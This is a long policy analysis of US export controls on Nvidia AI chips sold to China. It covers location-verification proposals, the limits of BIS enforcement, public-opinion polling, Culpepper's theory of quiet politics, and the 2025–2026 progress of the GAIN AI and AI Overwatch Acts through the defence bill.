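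### Nvidia's and China's objections

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that building hidden controls into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. This is a good objection to a remote off switch, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down hospitals or banks. It applies much less to a location check, which needs only a signed number and a clock. The check reveals roughly how far the chip is from the server and nothing about the chip's work.

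In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in much this way, which makes it hard to argue that the method is impractical. But an optional check will not catch a smuggler, who can decline to install it. Making it compulsory would mean building it into every chip's basic software, and any flaw would then affect every customer.

Beijing distrusts tracking features in American chips. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for such features in exported chips. Supporters of location checks can reply that publishing the design would let Chinese engineers confirm what the feature did. That would not settle Beijing's worry about what Washington might require next, which has some basis because the bill calls for a study of further features.

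The complaint matters less than it seems for efforts to stop diversion, because location checks would mainly monitor chips that are not supposed to be in China. It matters more for licensed H200s, which Beijing might refuse if they reported to an American server. The larger commercial risk is in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where customers could choose Huawei if they saw American chips as surveillance tools.

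### What a licensing officer can verify

BIS had about $191 million in fiscal 2025 for all its work, which also covers goods such as machine tools and chemicals. Nvidia now takes in that much revenue in under four hours. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, where much of the suspected diversion happens. The staff losses that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 have presumably made the shortage worse.

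A small staff can still do useful inspections if it chooses servers at random. Suppose 10% of the servers at a large site are dummies. An inspector who tests 30 servers has a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy, because the chance that all 30 are real is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But the inspector has to pick the servers and switch them on, because 30 checks may reveal nothing if the operator chooses the servers or the inspector only counts boxes. A signed reply from each chip would be better evidence than a serial number on a case, since a dummy cannot produce a signed reply.

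| Question | What an officer can check today | What the officer may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who is buying? | Company registers, ownership records and government lists, plus a visit before approval | An owner or customer behind a front company |
| What is in the shipment? | A laboratory test, for licensed sales from the United States to China | Chips outside the tested sample |
| Did the chips arrive? | Import records and an inspection afterwards | Dummy servers, if nobody switches them on |
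| Are they still there? | A repeat visit, or a location check if the owner has agreed to one | Chips moved between visits or kept offline |
| Who is using them? | The operator's customer list, contracts and payment records | Customers who rent through a reseller |

These checks are hardest in China, where American inspectors need the Chinese commerce ministry's agreement and the buyer will usually know a visit is coming. If Tencent or Alibaba buys H200s, an officer can be fairly confident about who is buying and what is in the boxes, but has to rely mostly on the buyer's word about how it uses the chips. BIS has the most influence before it approves a sale, so an officer who wants random inspections or regular location checks should make them conditions of the licence.

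## Measuring public opinion and the effect of public attention

American Compass' *AI and China Survey*, for which YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters between 1 and 5 May 2026, found that 58% wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China. By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to China. Officials can go against a majority for a long time because people vote on many issues at once and few choose a candidate over export licences.

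A politician may have more to fear from a rise in an issue's salience, meaning how much attention it gets, than from a larger majority against their position. Suppose 58% of voters want a ban, the other 42% would allow some sales, and one voter in 200 on each side would switch candidates over the issue. A candidate who backs sales would then lose a net (58 − 42) ÷ 200, or 0.08 percentage points. If opposition grew to 70%, the loss would still be only 0.2 points. But if opposition stayed at 58% and one voter in 20 on each side cared enough to switch, the candidate would lose 0.8 points, which could decide a close race.

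### Culpepper's argument

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers cared intensely about these rules, while most voters ignored them. Culpepper concluded that organised managers largely wrote the rules. He credits their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, who know less about the subject than the companies do. He thinks campaign donations matter much less.

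One of Culpepper's examples is a Dutch committee on takeover rules. Managers dominated it, and it seemed to achieve little. But *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, explains that the committee was a success for the managers, because their priority was to keep their defences against takeovers. Executive pay is his contrasting case, because voters do get angry about it. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his summary of the argument: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

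Companies also have influence without lobbying, because politicians worry that an unwelcome rule will drive investment away. Political scientists call this structural power. Strong public attention can offset it by turning politicians' focus back to their constituents, according to Pepper Culpepper of the Blavatnik School of Government.

Research on the European Union gives the theory some support beyond Culpepper's cases. *When and why does business lose* covers the positions of 1,043 companies, business associations, citizen groups and other non-state actors on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business defended its interests best when an issue caused little controversy and few people took part in the decision. A decade after his book, Culpepper agreed in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that populism had made politics noisier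 for companies, but he thought quiet politics was still common.

### What the theory predicts for chip exports

If Culpepper is right, Nvidia should do best in decisions that few people notice, such as how BIS defines a "linked" data centre, and worst in a well-publicised vote. More public attention should also lead to tighter controls, even if the share of people who oppose sales stays the same.

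The October 2022 controls fit poorly with the theory that low public attention helps business. BIS imposed them when few Americans had heard of the H100, and tightened them a year later after Nvidia redesigned its chips. Nvidia lost both times despite the low attention. One explanation is that legislators defer to companies when they have no other source of expertise, whereas the security agencies had their own view of what the chips could do. A company facing an expert regulator may do better by drawing attention to its case, as Huang did when he took Nvidia's case to the press and the President.

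American businesses also disagree about exports. A bill to make chipmakers serve American customers first had set off a lobbying fight by September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The theory does little to explain who wins when companies want opposite things.

If public attention stayed high for a year or more and BIS kept loosening the rules anyway, that would count against Culpepper's theory. A single restriction during a busy news month would be only weak evidence for it. Nvidia's unexplained halt in shipments came in such a month, but Beijing was already limiting imports. Analysts also have to measure attention separately from the outcome, because the theory cannot be tested if every defeat for Nvidia is treated as proof that the public was watching.

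### What Americans think of the sales

American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban, polled people in two steps. It first summarised the cases for and against selling AI chips to China and asked people to choose. It then described a compromise, selling chips "a year or two behind the most advanced ones", gave an argument for and one against, and asked again.

| | Ban all sales | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell the most advanced chips |
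|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Democrats | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Independents | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Generation Z | 39% | 49% | 12% |

Among Republicans, 67% wanted a full ban. The Generation Z figures come from only 122 people, so their margin of error is about nine points.

The current policy on the H200 is close to the compromise, so 58% of voters oppose it and 42% would accept it or go further. But 91% oppose selling Blackwells, as long as those count as the most advanced chips.

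The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy research group, asked about technology more broadly. It ran two surveys with NPR and the pollster Ipsos, of 1,025 adults on 13–15 March 2026 and 1,018 on 1–3 May. The Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that 69% support prohibiting American companies from selling China "sensitive high-tech products", including 87% of Republicans, 65% of independents and 61% of Democrats. Support was similar in 2025. Ipsos recruits its panel at random, so these results are more trustworthy than those of polls that rely on volunteers.

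The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, polled 1,023 likely voters online on 18 June 2026. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports support for and opposition to three bills before Congress. Of those polled, 66% supported the AI Overwatch Act and 13% opposed it. The MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on selling chipmaking machines to China, had 63% support and 14% opposition. The Chip Security Act had 60% support and 15% opposition. When asked which should be the higher priority for AI chips, 64% chose "Restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security" and 25% chose "Helping American companies sell more technology and compete in global markets".

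Republicans were the most restrictive group in all three organisations' results, although a Republican president allowed the sales. This fits a low-salience issue, on which a president's supporters may disagree with him without minding much. Greater attention could also change opinion, since some Republicans might come to approve of chip sales if they became a well-known Trump policy.

### How wording changes the answer

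From 9 to 15 April 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of "foreign policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI". *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports that 44% chose the neutral answer, 40% approved and 17% disapproved.

If we leave out the neutral answers, 70% favour restrictions (39.7 ÷ (39.7 + 16.7)), almost the same as the Chicago Council's 69%, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The same calculation for the other polls shows how much the results depend on the answer choices offered.

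| Survey and question | Restrict | Allow or oppose | Neutral or not sure | Restrict, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, technology restrictions | 40% | 17% | 44% | 70% |
| American Compass, full ban | 58% | 42% | Not offered | 58% |
| AI Policy Institute, sales or security | 64% | 25% | 11% | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, Chip Security Act | 60% | 15% | 24% | 80% |
| AI Policy Institute, MATCH Act | 63% | 14% | 23% | 82% |
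| AI Policy Institute, AI Overwatch Act | 66% | 13% | 21% | 84% |

The lowest figure in the last column comes from the question that proposed the toughest policy and gave the fullest account of the opposing arguments. The highest figures come from questions that described a bill in one sentence and did not mention its possible drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute told people that the AI Overwatch Act would "strengthen congressional oversight", which is hard to object to. Its description did not mention blocking sales, which the version now in the defence bill would do.

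The institute's question about priorities has a bigger flaw. One option restricts sales "when needed" for national security, so choosing it means accepting only that restrictions are sometimes needed. Even David Sacks could have picked it, since he wanted to sell China only older chips. In *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), the institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that voters see AI chips "primarily as a national security concern", but the questions mentioned security so often that the poll can't really show this.

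American Compass's question was fairer, but it began by telling people that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips. That is true, but many of them probably did not know it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% thought China was and 33% were not sure. The 58% is therefore an estimate of what voters would think after a short briefing that most of them have not had.

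The same opinions can produce different headline figures, depending on which answers a poll offers and which ones are counted together. Pew found that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 77% thought it at least somewhat important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), based on 2,000 people surveyed that spring, 72% rated American leadership at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 37% gave it a 10. When American Compass let people answer that AI is "not a race", a quarter did, and the share calling it important to win fell to about half.

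None of these questions about leadership shows whether people want to sell chips, because supporters and opponents of sales both say their policy would keep the United States ahead.

### When safeguards come before beating China

Several polls suggest that Americans care more about making AI safe than about winning the AI race. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed on 3–7 April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 76% put safety first and 12% innovation. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, also found safeguards more popular than leading China in technology.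 The campaign's members want copyright protection, so they had an interest in that result.

People seem less sure when a question makes the sacrifice plainer. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll that asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Respondents split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. "Slowing down" sounds like losing, whereas people can leave "stricter rules" for companies to worry about.

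Voters who put safety first can still oppose chip sales. Only 39% of Democrats in the American Compass survey thought it important to win an AI race, yet half wanted a complete ban on sales and most of the rest would have sold only older chips. The most popular answer among opponents of sales, when asked for their best reason, was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Politicians who defend export controls only as a way to win a race may therefore be neglecting a stronger argument.

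### How closely people have been following

Earlier Pew surveys found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI in general grew from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. But few Americans consider technology the country's most important problem. Gallup regularly asks people to name that problem in their own words, and through 2025 technology rarely drew more than about 1% of answers.

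These series do not isolate chip exports, which a worried voter might classify as an issue of China, trade or national security. Counts of news articles about Nvidia are also hard to use, because it is one of the world's most valuable companies and the counts mostly track its share price. A better measure would be a monthly count, starting before October 2022, of articles and congressional speeches that mention both AI chips and exports.

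The number of people without an opinion is a rough substitute. In the September poll, 2% were unsure whether they approved of Trump's performance as president, but 29% were unsure about his handling of AI policy. A similar share, 21–24%, answered "not sure" to the AI Policy Institute, even though it had just told them what each bill would do. Some of the 44% who chose Verasight's neutral answer may have carefully balanced views, but most probably had not thought much about the issue.

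In November 2026, Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, and Nvidia reinstated him at Trump's urging. Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Polling Is Bad News for Him* (2026) quotes the CNN journalist Aaron Blake, who wrote on 9 December that the affair had captivated Capitol Hill but that the rest of the country "isn't yet engrossed". At least three pollsters asked about the affair within about two weeks.

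| Poll | Against the intervention | For it | Against, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 27–30 November | 60% | 19% | 76% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 30 November–1 December | 48% | 32% | 60% |
| Washington Post-Ipsos, published 9 December | 71% | 24% | 75% |

The figures come from YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026), Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* and Political Wire. Rasmussen asked 1,121 likely voters whether the administration's push was justified, while the other two asked whether people approved of Trump's involvement or thought it appropriate. Differences in wording and sample may explain part of the gap.

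These polls measure what people think of Trump and Huang, and someone could dislike the reinstatement and still favour chip sales. In the Post-Ipsos poll, 57% called the reinstatement special treatment for the rich and powerful, according to Political Wire's *Majority Says Trump Went Too Far On Jensen Huang* (2026). That complaint has little to do with China. An earlier YouGov poll, on 13–16 November, was more relevant to export policy. In that poll, 54% thought the affair had compromised national security and 17% thought it had not.

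Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), a press release of 23 November, reports that voters want to pause Nvidia's sales to China and support investigations of the company. Since majorities already opposed the sales in May, the poll is weak evidence that the scandal changed anyone's mind. The scandal probably did more to make people notice a policy they already disliked, and under Culpepper's theory, that kind of change should hurt Nvidia.

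The effect of public attention may not last, because a scandal about a person can fade from the news well before a licence expires, and officials can wait for that to happen. The effect would last longer if a party made chip sales part of its campaign. Democrats were still looking for a message on AI after winning the midterm elections, according to PBS News' *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats more 2028 campaign* (2026), and the affair gave them one to try.

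### How AI's importance could help sellers

Seeing AI as vital to national power can make people afraid of losing markets, so chip sales will not necessarily become less popular as that belief spreads. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the technology industry sponsored, found that 69% of 1,978 registered voters worried that other countries were moving faster on AI. A seller can tell these voters that Huawei will take any customers Nvidia gives up, in China first and then elsewhere. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was still defending sales on 2 December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

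RAND's survey is slightly encouraging for supporters of chip sales. Respondents who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. So if more people learn about AI, they may care more about the United States leading without becoming more determined to hold China back. Their view of chip sales would then depend on which side persuaded them that its policy helped America lead.

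AI companies also gain structural power as the economy comes to depend on their investment. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump is building his legacy on a bet that what is good for these companies is good for America, and that the public has been hard to persuade (quoted in Political Wire's *The High Political Cost of Trump’s Loyalty to Jensen Huang* (2026)). Such a bet would give him reason to listen to Nvidia even when voters are paying attention.

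Many Americans want better relations with Beijing too. Before the May summit between Trump and Xi, 66% of voters told American Compass that Trump should seek more economic cooperation, and 12% wanted a harder line. Even the most hawkish group, who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and at least some chip sales, preferred cooperation by 55% to 24%. In the Chicago Council's survey, 72% supported lower tariffs in return for Chinese purchases of American farm goods.

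That goodwill has not extended to technology so far. Support for broad cuts in trade with China fell from 57% in 2021 to 34% in 2026, according to the Chicago Council, while support for banning sensitive technology sales held steady between 2025 and 2026. But neither organisation reports asking whether people would accept chip sales in exchange for Chinese concessions. A president could offer H200s in return for rare earths and soybean orders, and voters who dislike the sale might still support the deal as a whole.

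## Getting a decision past the White House and Congress

A president can approve a chip sale that most voters oppose, as Trump did with the H200 in December 2025. Congress can stop him only by passing a law, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The people best placed to stop a sale quickly are therefore those who work for the president. Opponents outside the administration have a better chance if they attach limits to a bill that he would find hard to veto.

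### Who can approve, block or reverse a sale

| Who | Power over a sale | What they have recently done |
|---|---|---|
| President | Settles disputes between departments, directs BIS, signs or vetoes bills | Allowed the H200, refused the B30A |
| Commerce Department | Writes the rules; grants, refuses and revokes licences through BIS | Approved 879,868 chips by May 2026 |
| Defense, State and Energy departments | Review each application and can appeal against Commerce's decision | Objected to some H200 exports, according to unnamed people |
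| Treasury | No regular vote on licences, but advises the president | Helped write the remote-access rule |
| Chairs of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking | Can advance or hold up export-control bills | Mast sponsored limits; Senator Tim Scott agreed to them in December 2026 |
| Chip companies | Choose whether to apply and whether to ship | Lobbied against new laws; Nvidia stopped shipping |
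| AI laboratories and advocacy groups | None, except persuasion | Anthropic and several conservative groups wanted tighter limits |

Committee chairs can often keep a measure out of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach other measures to it. The House and Senate each write a version, and a small group of negotiators settles the final text. The negotiators usually leave out a measure if the chair of the committee responsible for the subject objects, so they can drop a proposal with wide support in December without anyone voting against it.

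A measure that stays in the defence bill is hard for a president to stop. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 over matters unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him in just over a week.

### Five decisions in 2025

On 9 April 2025 NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Nvidia later disclosed that officials had told it on 9 April that it would need a licence to export the chip.

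Huang kept arguing that the ban helped Huawei, and Sacks and Lutnick came to defend sales on similar grounds. After Huang met Trump in July, the government agreed to license the chip. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected in a letter to Lutnick. About 20 former officials and policy experts also objected, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, but neither they nor Moolenaar had the power to block the licences.

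The licences came only in August, after Huang and Trump met again and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. American governments had long maintained that export controls imposed for national security were not negotiable. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the H20 and H200 decisions as a marked departure from that position.

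Huang had less success with the B30A. Trump said in August that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip, and before meeting Xi in Busan in October he said they would discuss Blackwell. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, trade representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick advised him against the sale. After the meeting, Trump said Blackwell had not come up, and the White House refused the B30A in November. Lutnick had supported selling the H20, so his opposition probably counted for more than that of someone who opposed every sale.

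Congress was meanwhile considering the GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren had offered as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025). The act would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before selling to China, and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price. The Senate adopted the amendment in a package of supposedly uncontroversial ones and passed the defence bill in October (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

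The House bill contained nothing similar, which left the matter to the negotiators. Microsoft supported the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Their positions match their interests, since Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips in huge quantities and would have gained priority as a buyer. MeriTalk reports that Banks also introduced the act as a separate bill in November, with support from Warren, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and two more Republicans.

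Nvidia led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, with White House backing, according to The Business Times. The final defence bill appeared on 7 December without the measure. The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025) highlighted the omission. On 8 December, Trump announced he would allow H200 sales.

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act got some of what they wanted in the January 2026 rule, which included safeguards for American orders. Banks's office wrote that the rule had incorporated the act's core principles. But Commerce can change the rule without a new law, which it could not have done with the act.

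### The AI Overwatch Act in 2026

Six days after the H200 rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Mast, the committee's chairman, sponsored the bill in response to Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. It was stricter than the proposal Trump had just helped to defeat.

The opposition came mostly from his own side. When a social media post called the bill an attack on presidential authority, Sacks reposted it with the word "Correct". Shortly before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers published very similar criticisms within two days. Two of the posts had the same typing error, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI", which suggests that both came from a common text. Khawam reports that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm with a history of undisclosed paid campaigns.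 Nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid for these posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to them.

Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in April. Three Republicans and three Democrats, including the two of them, were its original sponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank. In June the group organised a coalition letter asking Congress to add the measure to the defence bill and to treat exports of advanced AI chips like foreign military sales. Its staff said Beijing was closing the gap through smuggling, rented chips, distillation and domestic chip production (FDD Action).

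Mast tried to add his bill to the House's defence bill that month (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, almost entirely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). But the breakthrough came in the Senate, where Banks announced on 14 July that the AI Overwatch Act would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes offered by the senators in charge of the defence bill. The package also included the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

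The package then stalled for unrelated reasons. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, *Tech* (2026). The item also reported that the administration had not yet taken a public position on the three chip bills. By late August the administration opposed them, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

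Chalfant reported that three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, had sent House leaders a letter supporting the bills. American Compass noted that the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 and the MATCH Act 36 to 8. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed all three bills, as Rocco wrote in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

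In September trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, also asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. They argued that foreign customers would lose trust in American products if Washington seemed to control those products. Anthropic was the notable exception among the big AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Its chief executive has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Like Microsoft the year before, Anthropic also had a commercial reason for its position.

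Beijing also objected, and a spokesman for its embassy in Washington called for an end to "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The objection probably did the bills little harm in Congress, where supporters could cite it as proof that the limits would matter.

Democrats used Xi's state visit in September to demand votes. Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had let critical technology flow abroad under Biden and that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

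### November and December 2026

The investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, raised the question of whether the US government had supervised Nvidia's exports properly.

On 12 November Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China. Members of Congress criticised Lutnick for not adding dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List. Senior White House officials discussed whether to remove Lutnick, according to two people cited in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Huamani and Rugaber report that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said publicly that he was frustrated by how long the Commerce Department had taken to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

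Between 16 and 20 November, BIS released the remote-access rule, Nvidia disclosed its halt in shipments, Mast published the licence records, and Bessent said that older chips needed no further limits. Bessent's two statements are compatible, because he was criticising Commerce's handling of one customer while defending the policy of selling H200s to approved customers. As Treasury secretary, he was also speaking for a policy that Commerce formally runs.

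Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated, testified at a public hearing in Congress in early December and denied sharing sensitive information. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, led the hearing. He had agreed to the three chip bills shortly before it, so negotiators could include them. Huang's answers therefore cannot explain Scott's decision, though they may have strengthened support.

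The final text of the defence bill appeared on 8 December with all three measures in it. It is more than 4,000 pages long and also contains a ban on Chinese vehicles, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The version introduced in the U.S. House also authorises the work of the State Department and the intelligence agencies, water projects and forest management. A member who wanted to vote against the chip provisions would have to vote against all of that too.

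As of 9 December, neither chamber had passed the final text. The House could vote within days, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and Trump's signature. Huang was due to testify again on 10 December, to the House Intelligence Committee behind closed doors.

### What the act would do

The bill has gone through several versions. The fullest public text is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Warren introduced in April. It requires BIS to refuse every application to sell China a "restricted" chip. BIS may license a "covered" chip, but only after sending Congress the application and a set of certifications and waiting at least 30 days.

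| Chip | Treatment in the April text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B300, B30A | Banned | TPP of 21,000 or more |
| H200, MI325X | Licence possible after notice to Congress | TPP below 21,000, and on sale before 2026 |
| A new chip as fast as the H200 | Banned | First marketed after 1 January 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more |
| H20 | Licence possible after notice to Congress | Low TPP, but memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes a second |
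| A new chip identical to the H20 | Licence possible after notice to Congress | Just under the limits for new chips |

The third row is meant to stop Nvidia from again designing chips to fit just under a limit, though Nvidia could still make a new chip as weak as the H20 and ask for a licence. The text also exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, which Chinese companies have ordered in large numbers, might be exempt if Nvidia sold it as a workstation card, even if buyers installed it in servers.

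The certifications could restrict H200 sales more than the notice period does. BIS would have to certify that a sale would not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out almost any sale. If the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, selling China 100,000 H200s would cut the American lead from 10 times to about 9.5 times. To approve the sale, officials would presumably have to argue that such a small change does no harm.

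BIS would also have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, even indirectly. That would be awkward to certify for Alibaba or Tencent, both of which are on the Pentagon's 1260H list. A third certification covers American supplies of chips and their components, including high-bandwidth memory, which the January rule's limit on factory capacity does not cover.

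Congress would have more information under this system, but stopping a licence would still be hard. Mast's January version lets Congress block a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Khawam notes that Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block them, and none has succeeded.

The arms-sales process works mainly through informal talks. The State Department usually shows committee leaders a proposed sale in advance and waits if one of them objects. No law requires this, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored an objection to $8 billion of arms for Israel. Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the AI Overwatch Act would be more accommodating about chips.

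The April text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and then freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The summary of the July version in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) includes the certifications and the strategy but does not mention cancelling any licences. Cancellation would matter to Nvidia because most of the chips BIS approved by May have apparently not been delivered.

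By July the senators had also shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban would run until about June 2028, seven months before his term ends. A two-year ban would have left him only a few weeks to approve a sale. Even an 18-month delay would have a large effect, because at recent growth rates the world's stock of AI compute would increase about sixfold in that time, and a given shipment of Blackwells would matter correspondingly less.

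The final bill may go further on rented chips than the separate Remote Access Security Act. Chris McGuire told Reuters that the bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld). The Act would only have allowed Commerce to do so.

Congress has power over foreign commerce, so some critics' objection that the act intrudes on the president's control of foreign affairs looks weak. Khawam worries that a flat ban can outlast the reasons for it, because laws are so hard to repeal. The 18-month limit partly addresses that concern. He would prefer that Congress review sales of the most advanced chips case by case.

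### Did public attention make the difference?

The GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act can be compared fairly directly because both were in the Senate's defence bill before the final negotiations.

| | GAIN AI Act | AI Overwatch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | American orders come first | No Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months; certifications for older chips |
| Progress in the Senate | Passed with the defence bill in October 2025 | In the manager's amendment from July 2026 |
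| White House | Helped to remove it | Opposed it in August |
| Nvidia | Led the lobbying against it | Opposed it |
| Final defence bill | Left out, 7 December 2025 | Included, 8 December 2026 |

The theory of quiet politics predicts this pattern. The companies won in a private negotiation that few people were following, and lost a year later when chip exports were in the news. BIS's approvals also fit the theory, since it granted them while the applications were confidential.

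The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two acts would have had different effects. The GAIN AI Act could have held up sales that Trump wanted to allow. The AI Overwatch Act bans chips that he had already refused to sell, and Banks presents the ban as reinforcing the president's policy. The White House gives up less by accepting that ban, and it might have gone through in a quieter year.

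The decisions of 2025 do not follow the pattern closely either. The government stopped H20 sales with a private letter, when few voters knew what the chip was. The president publicly announced that H200 sales would be allowed, despite criticism from both parties. The B30A fits the theory better, since Trump talked publicly about Blackwell sales and then refused them, but his advisers' objections are enough to explain the refusal.

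The Huang affair is the most obvious cause of the change in 2026, but it came too late to explain all of it. Committees voted between January and April, and the Senate included the measures in July. The affair can explain the last step, at which the GAIN AI Act failed, because it gave Scott and the House leaders a reason to accept the bills and made it embarrassing for anyone to be seen removing them at Nvidia's request.

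Nvidia may also have suffered from losing Huang, its best lobbyist, who was briefly out of his job in November. His access to Trump seems to have helped with the H20. But he returned with Trump's support before the final text appeared, and the bills kept moving. He had evidently kept his access to the president but lost his standing in Congress, so the effect of his absence is hard to separate from that of the scandal.

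Advances in AI are harder to rule out as a cause because they continued all year. Models that find software flaws make computing power look more like a weapon, and the September accusations about distillation made Chinese laboratories look more threatening, so both could have increased support for the bills. But the Foreign Affairs Committee had already voted 42 to 2 in January, so few votes were left to gain there. The change came among the negotiators and party leaders who decided what went into the final bill, and they had reason to act in November regardless of what the latest models could do.

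The elections seem to have had little effect on the timing. They delayed the Senate's debate, but the final text appeared within a day of the previous year's date. They may have affected the bargaining. Democrats spent the autumn attacking Trump over export controls and won in November, so Republicans who expected a tougher bill in 2027 had a reason to settle for 18 months. There is no direct evidence that any of them reasoned this way.

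Beijing's reluctance to buy made the sales less worth defending. H200 sales in China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. Nvidia could therefore stop shipping and lose little revenue, which may help explain the halt in November. Low sales explain less about the bill, which mainly targets Blackwells. The industry was also still lobbying hard in September, when H200 sales were already small.

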